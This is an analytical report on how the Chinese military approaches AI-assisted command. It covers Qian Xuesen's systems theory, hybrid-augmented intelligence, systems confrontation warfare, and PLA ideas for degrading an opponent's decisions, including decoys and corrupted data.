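# AI-assisted command and human-machine decision-making in the Chinese military

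## Command, AI and how to read Chinese military sources

The People's Liberation Army (PLA) is the armed forces of the Chinese Communist Party and has about two million people in service. For a decade, its officers and researchers have written about using artificial intelligence in command to interpret sensor data, draft plans, advise commanders and, in some versions, make certain decisions itself. Party leaders have endorsed the general direction. Far less is public about the software PLA headquarters use, and most of the published writing is opinion about a future war.

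The AI would have to help with decisions like the one in this invented example. A PLA headquarters holding a river line learns that an enemy armoured column is driving toward a crossing in the south. The column will arrive at the crossing in 40 minutes and the only reserve needs 25 minutes to reach it, so the staff has 15 minutes to decide whether this is the main attack or a feint meant to draw the reserve away from the north.

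The staff starts by gathering drone video, radar tracks, intercepted radio traffic and reports from forward posts. It then assesses whether the column is bringing the bridging equipment it would need to cross a river, whether artillery is moving up behind it, and why the north has gone quiet. Next the staff drafts perhaps three plans (send the whole reserve, send half, or keep it back and shell the crossing). The commander chooses one on incomplete evidence, and the staff turns it into orders that name units, roads and times. Ten minutes later a drone finds the column halted in a wood, and the headquarters has to adjust the plan with the reserve already on the road.

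John Boyd, a US Air Force colonel, summarized this work in four steps that soldiers in many countries now use as shorthand: observe, orient, decide, act. Observing means gathering information. Orienting means assessing it, and this is when the staff catches or misses the feint. Deciding covers drafting plans and choosing one, and acting covers issuing the orders. The results feed the next round of observation, so the steps form a loop. Boyd was interested in what happens when two opposing sides each run this loop. If the enemy completes its loop first, the defenders' carefully chosen plan no longer fits the situation.

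PLA writers are fairly enthusiastic about the idea. Pollpeter and Kerrigan (2021) surveyed 52 Chinese articles in *The PLA and Intelligent Warfare*, written for the American research organisation CNA. They found writers arguing that AI would speed up the entire loop, from collecting intelligence to making the decision. Some concluded that this speed would favour whoever strikes first.

At the river, software could plausibly collate the reports in seconds and have three draft plans ready while the staff was still marking the map. It is less clear whether the software would recognise the feint. A feint is evidence the enemy has arranged to be misread, and if the software misreads it, a faster decision only sends the reserve to the wrong place sooner. Some PLA authors see this problem. *Is the PLA Overestimating the Potential of Artificial Intelligence?* (Takagi 2025) covers a year of theory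 articles in the PLA Daily, the military's official newspaper, and reports warnings that enemy deception and camouflage mix true data with false and that it is hard to check which is which.

### Who decides what

PLA theorists sort decisions into three levels of war: strategic, campaign (roughly what Western armies call operational) and tactical. Iida's *PLA's Perception about the Impact of AI on Military Affairs* summarises a 2019 article that gives examples of each, written by Yuan Yun and colleagues at the Academy of Military Science, the PLA's main research institute. Strategic decisions include when to start and stop fighting and how to control weapons that could cause mass casualties. Campaign decisions concern planning operations, assigning tasks and allocating resources. Tactical decisions include picking a target and giving permission to fire. In the river case, shelling the column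 is a tactical decision, moving forces between sectors of a whole front is a campaign decision, and carrying the war across the river is a strategic one.

The organisation follows these levels only loosely. The Central Military Commission (CMC), the party body that Xi Jinping chairs, leads the military as a whole. Theater commands, each responsible for a region, run military operations. The services (army, navy, air force and so on) build and train forces. China Daily's *Xi Jinping delivers report to CPC congress, stressing socialism* (2017) gives the official wording of this division of roles, which was then new. So in wartime, orders go from the CMC to a theater command and then to units, and reports and requests go back up the same chain.

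Every headquarters on that path has its own loop, and the time they take adds up. Suppose the reserve at the river belongs to the theater command. Within the 15 minutes, the local staff must assess the situation and send a request up, and staff further away must make a second assessment and send an order back down. The theater command has two obvious ways to shorten this. It can let the officer on the spot decide, or it can use networks and AI to see and decide fast enough to keep the decision itself.

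The second way better suits a party that insists on control of its army. At a Politburo study session in July 2026, Xi repeated that the barrel of the gun must always obey the party's command (Gokce 2026, *China's Xi urges modernization of national defense, armed forces*) and called for more military use of intelligent technology. Asia Society's *PLA Watch 25* covers the removal of six senior officers and links it to the patronage networks of Zhang Youxia, a former vice chairman of the CMC. It's hard to know how such purges affect officers' readiness to act without asking, but they probably don't increase it.

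### Informatized and intelligentized warfare

Nearly all of this literature is built around two terms. The first, informatized warfare (信息化战争), is war fought through networks, sensors and shared data. Iida traces the reasoning to the 2013 edition of *The Science of Military Strategy*, an Academy of Military Science book that names materials, energy and information as the three ingredients of war. Mechanized armies won by using materials and energy to destroy people and equipment. In informatized warfare, information lets the services fight jointly and efficiently, and non-physical means such as cyberattacks can paralyse the enemy's chain of command. The Integrated Command Platform, the shared software that the PLA built to replace its services' incompatible systems, belongs to this stage.

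Intelligentized warfare (智能化战争) is the stage the PLA expects next, in which AI shapes command, weapons and operations. Li Shijiang and colleagues at the PLA's National Defense University defined it as warfare "supported primarily by AI technologies and methods", which leaves much unspecified. Most of the writers Pollpeter and Kerrigan surveyed gave no explicit definition. At the river, for example, an informatized headquarters would have the column's position on every screen within seconds, and people would work out what it meant. In an intelligentized headquarters, software would also offer a judgment that the column is probably a feint, along with ranked plans for dealing with it.

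Chinese authors disagree about how sharply AI breaks with earlier warfare. Li Shijiang's group ranked AI with gunpowder and the steam engine, each of which made the armies of its day obsolete. Ren Zehua and Jing Bing of the Army Infantry College called intelligentized warfare the highest form of informatized warfare. Li Dapeng of the Naval University of Engineering took a position in between, arguing that AI is a continuation because it is a kind of information technology, but that it could still change war as much as nuclear weapons did, depending on how it develops.

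If intelligentization builds on informatization, a force with patchy networks and poor data has to fix those first, whereas a latecomer might skip ahead if intelligentization can be developed independently. The party has chosen to pursue both at once, along with mechanization. The Diplomat (2022) traces this approach to a July 2020 Politburo meeting at which Xi put forward the joint development of all three. On this view, China should not go through them in sequence, as the West did, and should use AI to help complete mechanization and informatization.

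### What the leadership has endorsed

In July 2017 the State Council, China's cabinet, issued a very long national plan for AI. Most of it concerns matters such as industry, courts, cities and health care. But in one clause, in a passage on sharing technology between civilian and military users, the council called for AI as "a strong support to command and decision-making, military deduction, defense equipment", in the wording of DigiChina's *Full Translation* (2017). "Military deduction" is a literal rendering of a Chinese term for wargaming.

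Three months later, Xi addressed the party's 19th congress. Xinhua's *党的十九大报告(双语全文)* (2017), the full official text of his report in Chinese and English, contains the phrase 加快军事智能化发展, "accelerate the development of military intelligentization". Pollpeter and Kerrigan quote Xi as calling on the PLA to do this, and they start their survey from the date of the speech, 18 October 2017. Takagi incorrectly writes that the concept was not mentioned in 2017.

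The official English translation may explain the slip, since it says "speed up development of intelligent military" and a search for "intelligentization" would find nothing. Even careful people confuse the terms. Iida's introduction once prints the Chinese characters for intelligentized warfare beside the English for informatized warfare.

The Chinese government's 2015 defence white paper described war as evolving toward informatization. The 2019 edition added that intelligentized warfare was "on the horizon". At the 20th congress in October 2022, Xi used the term three times, by Takagi's count, compared with once in the military section of the 2017 report. The English text in China Daily's *Party maps out path to progress* (2022) translates these as "smart technologies", "informatized and intelligent warfare", and "unmanned, intelligent combat capabilities". Xi also promised to improve the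 command system for joint operations, but in a separate sentence that does not mention AI.

In March 2026 Zhang Xiaogang, spokesman for the military delegation to China's legislature, listed intelligentization among the defence budget's priorities for the first time, according to 郭 (2026), in *国防支出首提“智能化”,专家解读:新域新质作战力量是重点*. The same article quotes Zhang Junshe, a Chinese military expert, as saying that mechanization was basically complete, informatization had made important progress, and intelligentization had only just started. His remark deserves some weight because he was speaking to a state newspaper and had no reason to play down the PLA's achievements.

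At the Politburo session of 30 July 2026, Xi called for more military application of unmanned intelligent technologies, further development of the network information system, and the gradual establishment of "an intelligent military system", according to Xinhua's *Xi Focus* (2026). The English readout does not mention command decisions. Of all these official passages, only the 2017 plan explicitly gives AI a role in such decisions. China's leaders undoubtedly want AI in the military, but the evidence that they want it to advise commanders consists of one clause in that plan and a large amount of writing by people at lower levels.

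### How much weight each kind of source can bear

Leadership guidance has the most authority and the least detail. It shows what the leadership intends and prompts many articles explaining it. *Dominating the Battlefield* (Zhao and Su, 2024), for example, was part of a series in the newspaper People's Navy meant to help naval personnel understand Xi's 2022 phrase about unmanned intelligent forces. Takagi found that 132 of about 370 theory articles in the PLA Daily dealt with intelligentization in 2023, the year after a congress speech on the subject, and that 40 of the 132 discussed military decision-making. Some of the writers surely believed what they wrote, but the count doesn't show how many did and how many were only following the guidance.

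Doctrinal textbooks show what the PLA's senior schools teach officers to expect, so they reflect slow-changing institutional intentions. The National Defense University published its own *Science of Military Strategy* in 2020, and *Codifying intelligentized warfare*, a doctoral student's commentary (Mayer 2025), describes it as a decisive doctrinal turn. Mayer also reads the book as presenting AI as a way to speed up centralized decisions rather than to delegate them, which would fit the party's preferences. "Codifying" is probably too strong a word, because a textbook is not an order and Pollpeter and Kerrigan, whose articles run to December 2020, concluded that the PLA had yet to reach an official understanding of what intelligent warfare is.

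The PLA Daily is the official newspaper of the CMC, and foreign analysts rightly treat it as authoritative, but a signed theory article is still its writer's opinion. Pollpeter and Kerrigan caution that the ideas in their sample may not represent official policy. Most of the writers want people to stay in command, while a minority expects machines to replace them completely, and both views can't be policy. Publication does show that editors considered a view fit to print, so a run of similar articles shows the range of acceptable opinion.

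The foreign studies by Iida, Takagi, and Pollpeter and Kerrigan all draw heavily on this one newspaper, so their agreement is closer to evidence from one source than from three independent ones.

Military journals carry longer arguments by more specialised authors, but these are also opinions. *Китайські військові підтверджують провідну роль штучного інтелекту у майбутніх війнах* (Сизов, 2026), a Ukrainian report from August 2026 that appears to translate Bloomberg's coverage, describes two articles in the journal China Military Science. In one of them, Major General Zhu Xiaoqian, who heads the PLA's Army Engineering University, argued that algorithms should produce optimal plans and that AI should automate decisions in real time. Zhu's rank makes the article worth reading, but the word "should" marks these as recommendations. Zhu also urged the PLA to gather vast amounts of combat data,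 which, if anything, suggests that it doesn't have them yet.

Technical papers provide a different kind of evidence. If engineers report that a neural network can tell feints from real attacks in simulated battles, then a prototype exists and has worked at least once, on scenarios its makers chose. The paper can't show that any headquarters wanted the program or could supply it with real data during operations. AlphaGo, the program that beat a Go champion in 2016 and that PLA theorists still cite, also had complete information about the board, which a military staff never has about a battlefield.

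Procurement notices rank low in authority because a purchasing office writes them, but they can be more useful than a general's essay. A request for proposals is still evidence of intention, but it shows that a particular military buyer wanted a particular thing and had a budget for it. A contract award also shows that the buyer hired someone to build it. Neither shows that the supplier delivered or that the product worked.

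Company claims rank lowest as evidence. A firm exhibiting at an arms show may have a working prototype or only a video, and it has a strong incentive to describe either one as a system in service. Evidence of use has to be more specific. It should name a unit, give a date, describe officers working with the software in an exercise, and ideally include a complaint about what went wrong.

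## Systems-engineering theory: Qian Xuesen and the joining of human and machine judgment

Chinese systems engineers made a general case for joining human and machine judgment decades before PLA officers wrote about intelligentized warfare. Much of it goes back to Qian Xuesen (1911–2009), a rocket engineer who left the United States in 1955, led China's missile programme and later turned to systems theory. He was interested in how to make decisions about systems such as a national economy, which are too complex to describe with equations and too large for any one expert to understand.

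Qian called such a system an "open complex giant system" (开放的复杂巨系统). He set out the theory in a 1990 article with Yu Jingyuan and Dai Ruwei. *The Formation of the Concept "Open Complex Giant System"* (2004), a study of his speeches, articles and letters, traces how he arrived at the term in stages, from "giant system" to "complex giant system" and finally the full phrase.

A giant system has an enormous number of parts. The atoms in a laser are one example, but they are of few kinds and interact in simple ways, so physicists can treat them statistically. A complex giant system has many kinds of parts, arranged in layers and related in intricate ways. Qian's examples included the human brain and society. The system is open if it exchanges matter, energy and information with its surroundings, so nobody can calculate its behavior without accounting for those surroundings. An army at war seems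 to fit this description, and its surroundings include an enemy trying to destroy it.

An English version of the article followed in 1993. In its abstract, which P2P Foundation's *Methodology for the Study of Open Complex Giant System* reproduces, Qian, Yu and Dai reject reductionism for these systems and call their own method "the only feasible alternative". Reductionism here means taking a system apart, finding the laws of each piece and adding the pieces up again. A model built this way leaves out whatever arises from the relations between the pieces, and the modeller has no general theory for deciding which relations matter. Experienced people often know, but each knows only a part of the system, and none can work out in their head what a dozen interacting guesses imply.

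Miao Dongsheng, a philosopher at Renmin University, gives examples of the failure in *系统科学的难题与突破点*. He writes that operations research did well on well-structured problems but largely failed on badly structured ones, and that attempts to describe living organisms with linear control theory produced nothing of substance. This is decent evidence against pushing simple models too far, but it doesn't show that only one alternative works. Weather forecasters, for example, get useful predictions about a vast open system mostly from computation.

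The case for the human role also depends on what computers can do. *Open Giant Intelligent Information Systems*, an engineering paper from the same school, justifies that role on the grounds that computers at the time could not simulate people's qualitative intelligence. Language models now produce at least plausible qualitative judgments, so anyone making the argument today has to show that people's judgments are better or give another reason why people should decide.

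### Metasynthesis and the workshop hall

Qian and his colleagues proposed a method called metasynthesis (综合集成). *Some developments in the studies of Meta-Synthesis system approach* (Gu and Tang, 2003) describes it as combining information with the knowledge of various experts, and quantitative methods with qualitative knowledge. Specialists from several fields first discuss the problem and form hypotheses, in words, about what drives it. Modellers turn the hypotheses into variables and equations, estimate the numbers from available data, and run the model under different policies. The specialists then review the results and try to explain any that seem wrong. The model may be missing a relation or using an outdated figure, or it may be right and their intuition wrong. The modellers revise the model, and the group repeats the process until the specialists' judgments converge.

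*Meta-synthesis approach to complex system modeling* summarises this as moving "from qualitative hypothesis to quantitative validation". "Validation" is too strong a word, because a model's results can match what its makers expect and still be wrong.

The early work was civilian. Yu Jingyuan's group at the 710 Institute, now part of China's state space corporation, combined experts' experience with data to study price subsidies, pricing and wages, according to *Hall for Workshop of Metasynthetic Engineering*, a 2021 review by Wang Danli, Zheng Nan and Liu Chenglin of the Chinese Academy of Sciences.

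Their title is the usual English name for the setting that Qian proposed in 1992 (综合集成研讨厅), where "workshop" means a seminar. The hall has an expert component (the people), a machine component (the computers, models and network) and a knowledge component (data, theory and records of past cases). Qian wanted to build it from academic seminars, AI, military command networks and combat simulation, among other things. He was therefore borrowing from the military well before PLA authors borrowed from systems theory.

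Suppose a theater command asks a hall how many tonnes of supplies to stockpile on an island before a 30-day fight there, given that the enemy will attack the ports. The knowledge component supplies the figures: the garrison uses 3,000 tonnes a day, and each of the island's three ports can unload 2,000. A naval officer expects the main problem to be sunk ships, while a port engineer expects it to be wrecked berths. The modellers simulate both and find that more than enough ships would remain even after heavy losses. But if the enemy knocks out two ports on the first day, only 2,000 tonnes a day come ashore, and the garrison is 30,000 tonnes short by the end of the 30 days.

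The engineer objects that the ports would not stay in ruins for a month, because repair crews could restore each one to half capacity in five days. When the modellers add repairs, 4,000 tonnes a day come ashore from the sixth day, so a stockpile of 5,000 tonnes covers the gap. An intelligence officer then points out that the enemy can see the repairs and will strike again. The 5,000 tonnes are still just enough if strikes come every ten days, but the garrison needs 14,000 if they come every seven.

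The rounds have helped a good deal here. The staff no longer argues about ships, and everyone can see that the answer depends on the interval between strikes. But the enemy chooses that interval and no database contains it, so ten days would still be a guess even if the specialists all agreed on it.

Experts may also converge for bad reasons. Wang Danli and Dai Ruwei, who worked on the hall, studied the convergence of expert opinion in papers of 2001 and 2002. The Delphi method, which the American research organisation RAND developed in the 1950s, also takes experts through repeated rounds, but it keeps them anonymous so that nobody defers to the most senior person. Qian's hall brings experts together to talk, so in an army they could quickly converge by deferring to a general in the room.

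The procedure suits questions that allow weeks of study, such as a supply plan or a force structure. The staff in the earlier river example had 15 minutes, which probably isn't enough for one round.

### Hybrid-augmented intelligence

Hybrid-augmented intelligence (混合增强智能) is a later Chinese research programme that could, in theory, work at that speed. Zheng Nanning of Xi'an Jiaotong University and colleagues described it in a 2017 survey, *Hybrid-augmented intelligence*, and the national AI plan of that July included it as a line of basic research. Their premise, which resembles Qian's, is that no machine, however intelligent, can completely replace people, because the problems people face are open-ended and full of uncertainty. The survey divides the field into two forms, which have very different consequences for command.

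In the human-in-the-loop form, a person takes part while the system is running. Engineers train a model on labelled examples, and for each new case it produces an answer and a confidence score. The system uses the answer if the score is above a set threshold and otherwise passes the case to a person, whose judgment replaces the machine's. It then stores the corrected case and learns from it, so it should need less help with similar cases.

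At the river, the model might estimate a 55 per cent chance of a real attack and refer the case to an intelligence officer, who notices that the column has no bridging equipment and marks it as a feint. The next time a column has no bridging equipment, the model should rate a feint as more likely.

This design is sensible when the model is uncertain about the cases it gets wrong, as is often true in medicine, one of the fields Zheng's group had in mind. It is less suited to war, where a good feint could leave the model 97 per cent confident and wrong, so no officer would see the case. The system also needs correct answers to learn from. If the officer guessed wrong about the column and nobody found out, the system would be trained on that error.

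The threshold also determines workload. If a headquarters receives 1,000 reports an hour and the system passes 5 per cent of them to one officer, that officer has to settle 50 an hour, or one every 72 seconds. Raising the threshold sends more cases to people and slows everything down, while lowering it leaves more decisions to the machine. Whoever sets this number, which may look like a technical parameter, is therefore partly deciding who commands.

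In the other form, based on cognitive computing, engineers build features of human thinking into the machine so that nobody needs to be present when it decides. Zheng's group discusses intuitive reasoning, models of cause and effect, and memory that changes with experience. Such a program would be meant to flag the missing bridging equipment as suspicious without human help, because it has some representation of what an army needs to cross a river.

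"Hybrid" can describe a system that prompts an officer for input or one designed to rely less on the officer. A PLA author who calls for hybrid intelligence therefore hasn't yet said whether people would still make the decisions.

### From theory to military programmes

Lieutenant General Liu Guozhi, then director of the CMC's Science and Technology Commission, gave the best-known military endorsement when he said that "human-machine hybrid intelligence will be the highest form of future intelligence" (translated in *Minds at War*, Kania 2020). *Command Confrontation* (Kania 2025) translates the same Chinese term as "composite" instead of "hybrid" and dates the remark to 2016. But the two Chinese media reports in its footnote are from March and October 2017, so 2017 is the safer date.

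Liu's sentence carries weight because his commission guided military technology and funded research. But in it he was predicting the future of intelligence in general, and he didn't mention commanders, say that people would have a veto or choose between Zheng's two forms.

Most of the projects that Kania links to this interest have little to do with staff work. The commission funded research on human-machine interaction at Tsinghua University. The Academy of Military Science and a state rocket academy each set up joint laboratories with Tianjin University, focused on human-machine hybrid intelligence. At the PLA's National University of Defense Technology, a team had worked on brain-computer interfaces for more than 20 years and could use electrical signals from the scalp to operate a robot, drive a vehicle or control a computer. Hu Dewen, who led the programme, said the aim was to improve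 equipment by combining high-functioning machines with human intelligence. Tong Li, at the PLA's Information Engineering University, reportedly got a drone or robot to respond to brain signals.

These were real institutions with named researchers and, in some cases, working demonstrations, so they are firmer evidence than a theory article. But an interface that conveys a person's intention to a machine faster does not help a staff tell a feint from an attack. Most of the work of building a hybrid decision-support system for PLA commanders would be in the models, the data and the rules for handing a case over between person and machine.

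The CMC Joint Staff Department came closer to that subject. Kania reports that its August 2016 commentary in the party journal Qiushi urged the PLA to use AI's "tremendous potential" in operational command, planning and decision support. The department is well below Xi but much closer to him than a newspaper columnist is. Its commentary appeared almost a year before the national AI plan, though it was only a recommendation.

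### Did Qian shape the designs?

Qian is a national hero, so Chinese writers have strong reasons to cite him whether or not they use his ideas. Some of the writing about him is close to devotional. Ma Ainai, in *学习“钱学森的科学思想”*, sorts his virtues into a scheme based on the five elements of traditional Chinese thought and says that no master in the world surpasses him. A citation of Qian is therefore weak evidence of his influence. The evidence is stronger if a design includes a distinctive feature of his work that an engineer who had never read him would probably have left out, such as having a group of experts dispute a model's results over several rounds.

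Hu Xiaofeng of the PLA's National Defense University comes closest to passing this test, as an influential PLA thinker whose work draws directly on Qian's hall. According to Wang, Zheng and Liu, he and his colleagues, guided by metasynthesis, proposed an architecture called XOD for a workshop environment to support military strategic decisions. Their review also includes the structure of a workshop system for strategic decisions, alongside systems for macroeconomic policy and for responding to catastrophes. Hu is still part of the current debate. Kania calls him a leading expert on wargaming and notes that in 2023 he expected ChatGPT to be useful for data analysis and decision support.

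XOD is only a design, though, and is not evidence that the university built the hall or that a commander ever changed a plan because of it.

Qian's influence is less certain in the work of Wang Fei-Yue, an automation researcher at the Chinese Academy of Sciences. Wang's *H. S. Tsien's Concept for Intelligence and Parallel Intelligence* (2015) starts from the Chinese word for laser, which Qian coined in 1964, and from Qian's later idea of "activating" information so that people can use it in decisions. It then proposes an "activator" for intelligence based on Wang's own ACP method, which tests options on an artificial copy of a system running in parallel with the real one. The aim may well be Qian's, but the method is Wang's, and most of it doesn't depend on the references to Qian. Wang also co-authored Zheng's 2017 survey, so the two traditions share people as well as premises. This overlap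 makes influence plausible but doesn't show which design choices came from whom.

Other military researchers took up similar problems with no obvious need for Qian's ideas. *体系开发规律和科学途径* (2006), by Zhang Zuiliang, Huang Qian and Li Luyang of the Academy of Military Science, discusses how to develop systems made up of other systems, such as integrated air defence. It takes its starting definition from a standard Chinese dictionary and matches it to the English term "system of systems". American engineers faced the same problem and used the same vocabulary, so a PLA paper about complex systems isn't by itself evidence of Qian's influence.

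Wang, Zheng and Liu want to revive the workshop hall, but they write that its use stayed limited because people understood it poorly and the technology of the time was inadequate. They also report Miao's complaint that metasynthesis stresses application too much and still lacks a theoretical system.

Wang, Zheng and Liu expect big data, cloud computing and AI to help. They are probably right about the machine component, since a simulation that once took days might now take minutes. But faster computers do little to shorten the time specialists would need to argue about the results.

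## Operational theory: command as the main target in a contest of systems

PLA theorists describe modern war as a contest between whole operational systems, which they call systems confrontation (体系对抗). In their view, a side wins by stopping the other side's system from working, an approach they call system destruction warfare (体系破击战). *Systems Confrontation and System Destruction Warfare* (Engstrom, 2018), a RAND report, pieces the theory together from PLA textbooks, newspapers and journals.

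PLA authors drew the idea largely from the 1991 Gulf War and the 1999 Kosovo War. In Kosovo, much of the Yugoslav army survived, but Belgrade still lost because its forces could no longer function as a whole. The PLA concluded that a side can win without destroying the enemy's army. In both wars, though, a US-led coalition fought a much weaker opponent, so they are poor evidence of what would happen in a war between equals.

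### The parts of an operational system

The PLA would assemble an operational system (作战体系) for a particular campaign, and most of it does not exist in peacetime. It usually has five components. The reconnaissance intelligence system monitors the battlefield with satellites, aircraft, radar and sonar. The command system interprets the reports and issues orders. The firepower strike system, which includes aircraft, missiles, ships and ground forces, attacks physical targets. The information confrontation system jams, hacks and deceives the enemy and defends its own side against the same methods. The support system provides supplies, repairs, weather forecasts and communications. Some PLA authors count four components and others seven, but Engstrom found essentially the same functions in every version.

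The command system consists of commanders and their staffs, their command posts, and the networks and software that carry intelligence, plans and orders, which the PLA calls the command information system. A small campaign has one tier of command and a theater-wide war has three. The campaign commander works from the main command post, which Engstrom describes as the central nervous system of the whole force.

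In a 2013 textbook, Ni Tianyou and Wang Shizhong described a part of the command information system that would propose options to the commander, weigh their benefits and drawbacks, draft the orders and suggest changes as the battle develops. The textbook appeared four years before Xi called for intelligentization, so AI would be upgrading a function that was already part of the PLA's concept of the system. The description doesn't show that anyone had built the software, and Engstrom warns that many of the capabilities he describes were still aspirations.

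PLA authors often describe the benefit of joining these components as 1 + 1 > 2. If one component fails badly, the result is 1 + 1 < 2, because the others depend on it. For example, a missile crew that relies on distant radars for its targets can do little once the data stops.

### Losing a radar and losing the post

Suppose a small coastal force has three radars, one command post and four missile batteries. Each radar finds four targets an hour and each battery can engage three. The post receives the radar reports and assigns each target to a battery that is free and in range, so the force engages 12 targets an hour.

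If the enemy destroys a radar, the command post has eight contacts an hour to assign instead of twelve. The force loses a third of its output, though the staff may recover some of that by moving another radar. If the enemy destroys the command post instead, every radar and battery still works, but the batteries must find targets with their own short-range sights. If each battery finds one target an hour, the force engages at most four an hour, a third of its original output, and fewer if two batteries pick the same target.

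This result assumes that everything goes through the post. Suppose the commander has left a standing order that, if the post falls silent, three of the batteries take data directly from the nearest radar. Those three then engage nine targets an hour between them, and the fourth finds one on its own, for a total of ten. Losing the post now does less damage than losing a radar. The batteries still can't compare all the contacts and notice that most are decoys, or save missiles for a landing on another beach. The post's value as a target therefore depends on how many decisions its commander has kept there.

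### Choosing what to hit

Engstrom found four kinds of target in PLA writing, in rough order of importance:

- the flow of information, especially the data links that feed the enemy's commanders
- essential capabilities, such as command, reconnaissance and firepower
- the physical sites and networks behind those capabilities, which may take a great many precision strikes
- the timing of the enemy's cycle of reconnaissance, control, attack and evaluation

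An attack on timing might destroy a launcher just before it receives its orders. The delay could matter more than losing the launcher, because the enemy headquarters has to notice the loss, find another launcher and start the cycle again, and the target may have moved by then.

*Emulating China's Systems Confrontation Warfare Concept for U.S. Army Training* (2025), published by the US Army's training command (TRADOC), describes the PLA as first disabling command systems, then attacking high-tech weapons and support systems, and finally trying to undermine morale. This mostly fits Engstrom's order, since cutting a commander's data links is one way to disable command. TRADOC was writing for exercise designers, who need an opponent with a definite plan, so its sequence is probably tidier than PLA thinking. Engstrom says PLA authors were still debating the order of importance.

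### Multi-domain precision warfare

According to the US Defense Department's 2022 report to Congress on the Chinese military, the PLA began discussing a new core concept in 2021, multi-domain precision warfare (多域精确战). The PLA would use a network of sensors and command posts, along with big data and AI, to quickly find the key weak points in an opponent's operational system. Forces from several domains (land, sea, air, space, cyberspace and the electromagnetic spectrum) would then strike those points together.

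The term "system destruction warfare" may not last. Teaching slides from the American National Defense University (unrelated to the PLA school of the same name) pair it with "multi-domain integrated joint ops," which they describe as an idea the PLA is developing. This could be the same concept under a new name or a broader concept.

The task predates the enthusiasm for AI. In a 2003 book on joint firepower warfare, Hu Xiaomin and Ying Fucheng told planners to find the bottlenecks in the enemy's system by working out each target's "degree of influence" on it. In principle, software could do this by mapping the enemy's sensors, command posts, weapons and links, removing items from the map, and calculating how much the rest could still do. It would then match the most damaging combination of targets to the available missiles, jammers or hackers.

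A staff can find the bottleneck in a force with three radars and one command post without AI, but a system with 200 important sites has 19,900 possible pairs of targets and more than 1.3 million possible sets of three. The staff can't compare these by hand, and the best set may include a relay station that no officer would have picked. Some of the PLA Daily articles that Takagi surveyed predict that AI will find enemy weaknesses people are unaware of.

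The calculation depends on the accuracy of the map. If the map omits one of the enemy's buried cables, the software may recommend destroying a radio relay that the enemy can do without. Computing power is another limit. Takagi reports an argument that battlefield networks have so many nodes and interactions that only quantum computers could learn fast enough to keep up, which would put the full version of the idea some way off.

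PLA authors expect AI at the command post to help assess the PLA's own plan as well as the enemy's weak points. It would estimate how likely the commander's chosen action is to succeed, suggest changes if the risk is high or the effect low, and track the state of each unit so that it can recommend moving forces in time. In the coastal example, it might warn that two batteries will run out of missiles within the hour and propose shifting a third to cover for them. A warning like this is useful, fairly modest help that depends on information the PLA should have about its own units. Estimating the chance of success is much harder, because it also depends on what the enemy does.

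### Intelligence dominance

The contest over judgment is called intelligence dominance (制智权), where "intelligence" means the ability to think, not the collection of secrets. The term extends earlier ideas about military control. In the last century, commanders sought control of the air to win on land or at sea. In systems confrontation, PLA writers put control of information first, because forces need it to find and hit targets in the other domains.

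Intelligence dominance goes a step further, because one side can understand equally good data sooner than the other. If two coastal forces receive the same 12 contacts and one recognises within a minute that eight are decoys, that force has the advantage even though its radars are no better.

PLA authors started using this vocabulary before anyone had settled its meaning. Iida quotes Ren Zehua and Jing Bing on "intelligence superiority" (智能优势), which they expect to bring new advantages in decisions and actions. Liu Haimin and Guo Qiucheng wrote that the struggle for control would shift from information, sea and air toward intelligence, space and networks. Capturing the dominance of intelligence was the title of a February 2019 article by Dong Jianmin, who argued that human brains can't process the changing mass of battlefield information, so commanders who rely on themselves alone decide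 too late. He proposed software that prompts commanders with up-to-date analysis.

A commander cannot use any of this to tell who is ahead. An air force can judge its control of the air by whether its aircraft come back, but a staff may not learn that its judgment was worse than the enemy's until it has lost. The term is more useful for identifying what to compete over than for measuring who is winning.

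### Ways to spoil an opponent's decisions

A side can also gain an advantage by making the enemy's judgment worse. PLA textbooks give a long list of methods, many of which do not involve AI.

The most direct way to attack command is to cut or falsify the data it relies on. In a 2013 textbook on information operations, which Engstrom uses heavily, Ye Zheng describes jammers that drown out radar echoes or create false ones, and others that delay or distort navigation signals. Hackers can pose as legitimate users and alter the information a network stores. Falsifying data is usually worse for the victim than cutting it. If one radar in the coastal force goes blank, the staff knows it and has eight real contacts. If the same radar reports four false contacts, the batteries still fire at 12 targets an hour but waste a third of their shots, and the staff may think everything is working.

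Deceiving an algorithm targets the next step, when software interprets the data. PLA authors discuss this mostly as a danger to their own side. Takagi found warnings that an adversary might contaminate training data, and that a model trained on incomplete data could learn the wrong lessons. The same methods would also work against an American model.

The PLA could also use older deception methods against an enemy's AI models. Its textbooks describe feint maneuver groups (佯动集团), which imitate larger or nonexistent units to mislead enemy commanders, and decoys that reproduce the heat, light and radio emissions of real equipment. If a model identifies an armoured battalion by those emissions, a good decoy may fool it. A staff fooled by a decoy might be luckier or more suspicious next time, but every headquarters running the same model could repeat the mistake until someone retrained it.

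A force can also win by overloading its opponent, without deceiving anyone. Ye describes "barrage attacks", in which many computers flood one computer or network with requests and invalid information until it can't cope. The stated target is the machine, but Dong's argument about human brains implies that people have limits too. Suppose the coastal post has one officer assessing 12 contacts an hour, at five minutes each. If the enemy adds 18 decoys, the officer must either spend two minutes on each contact or leave 18 of the 30 unexamined. PLA authors also propose concentrating elite units so that the enemy has to speed up its operations to target them, which would similarly strain its staff.

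Finally, an attacker can try to influence the commander personally. The textbooks recommend studying how enemy commanders think and then feeding them false information that leads to what one passage calls "a rational mistake", meaning a decision that is sensible given what the commander believes. For instance, a cautious general might hold back the reserve after seeing false signs of a second landing. AI could help by analysing the general's past decisions, although people have long done this without it.

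### Is the aim to control the enemy's will?

Takagi, a colonel in Japan's Ground Self-Defense Force, gives the most dramatic reading of these ideas in *New Tech, New Concepts*. He argues that the core of intelligentized warfare is direct control of the enemy's will, including the will of senior commanders. His main example comes from the Chinese strategist Pang Hongliang, who imagined a tiny unmanned device, perhaps disguised as a small animal, slipping into a decision-maker's room. The device would deliver demands and threaten the decision-maker or their family, or use drugs or some future form of mind control.

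Takagi acknowledges that this is not an official plan. He gives it weight because Pang had been writing about intelligentized warfare since 2004 and the Chinese leadership later adopted the concept. But Xi can endorse intelligentization without endorsing all of Pang's ideas about it. Takagi also lists better information processing and faster decisions with AI among the features Chinese researchers ascribe to such warfare. Both improve the PLA's own command and don't require influencing the enemy's thinking.

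He has some support from other PLA writers. Iida reports that Li Yi described "cognitive confrontation" as removing or reducing enemy commanders' ability to decide and their will to resist. In June 2019 Dong Jianmin went further and wrote of controlling the enemy's thoughts and consciousness. Four months earlier, Dong had wanted software to help the PLA's own commanders keep up, so at least one author held both views.

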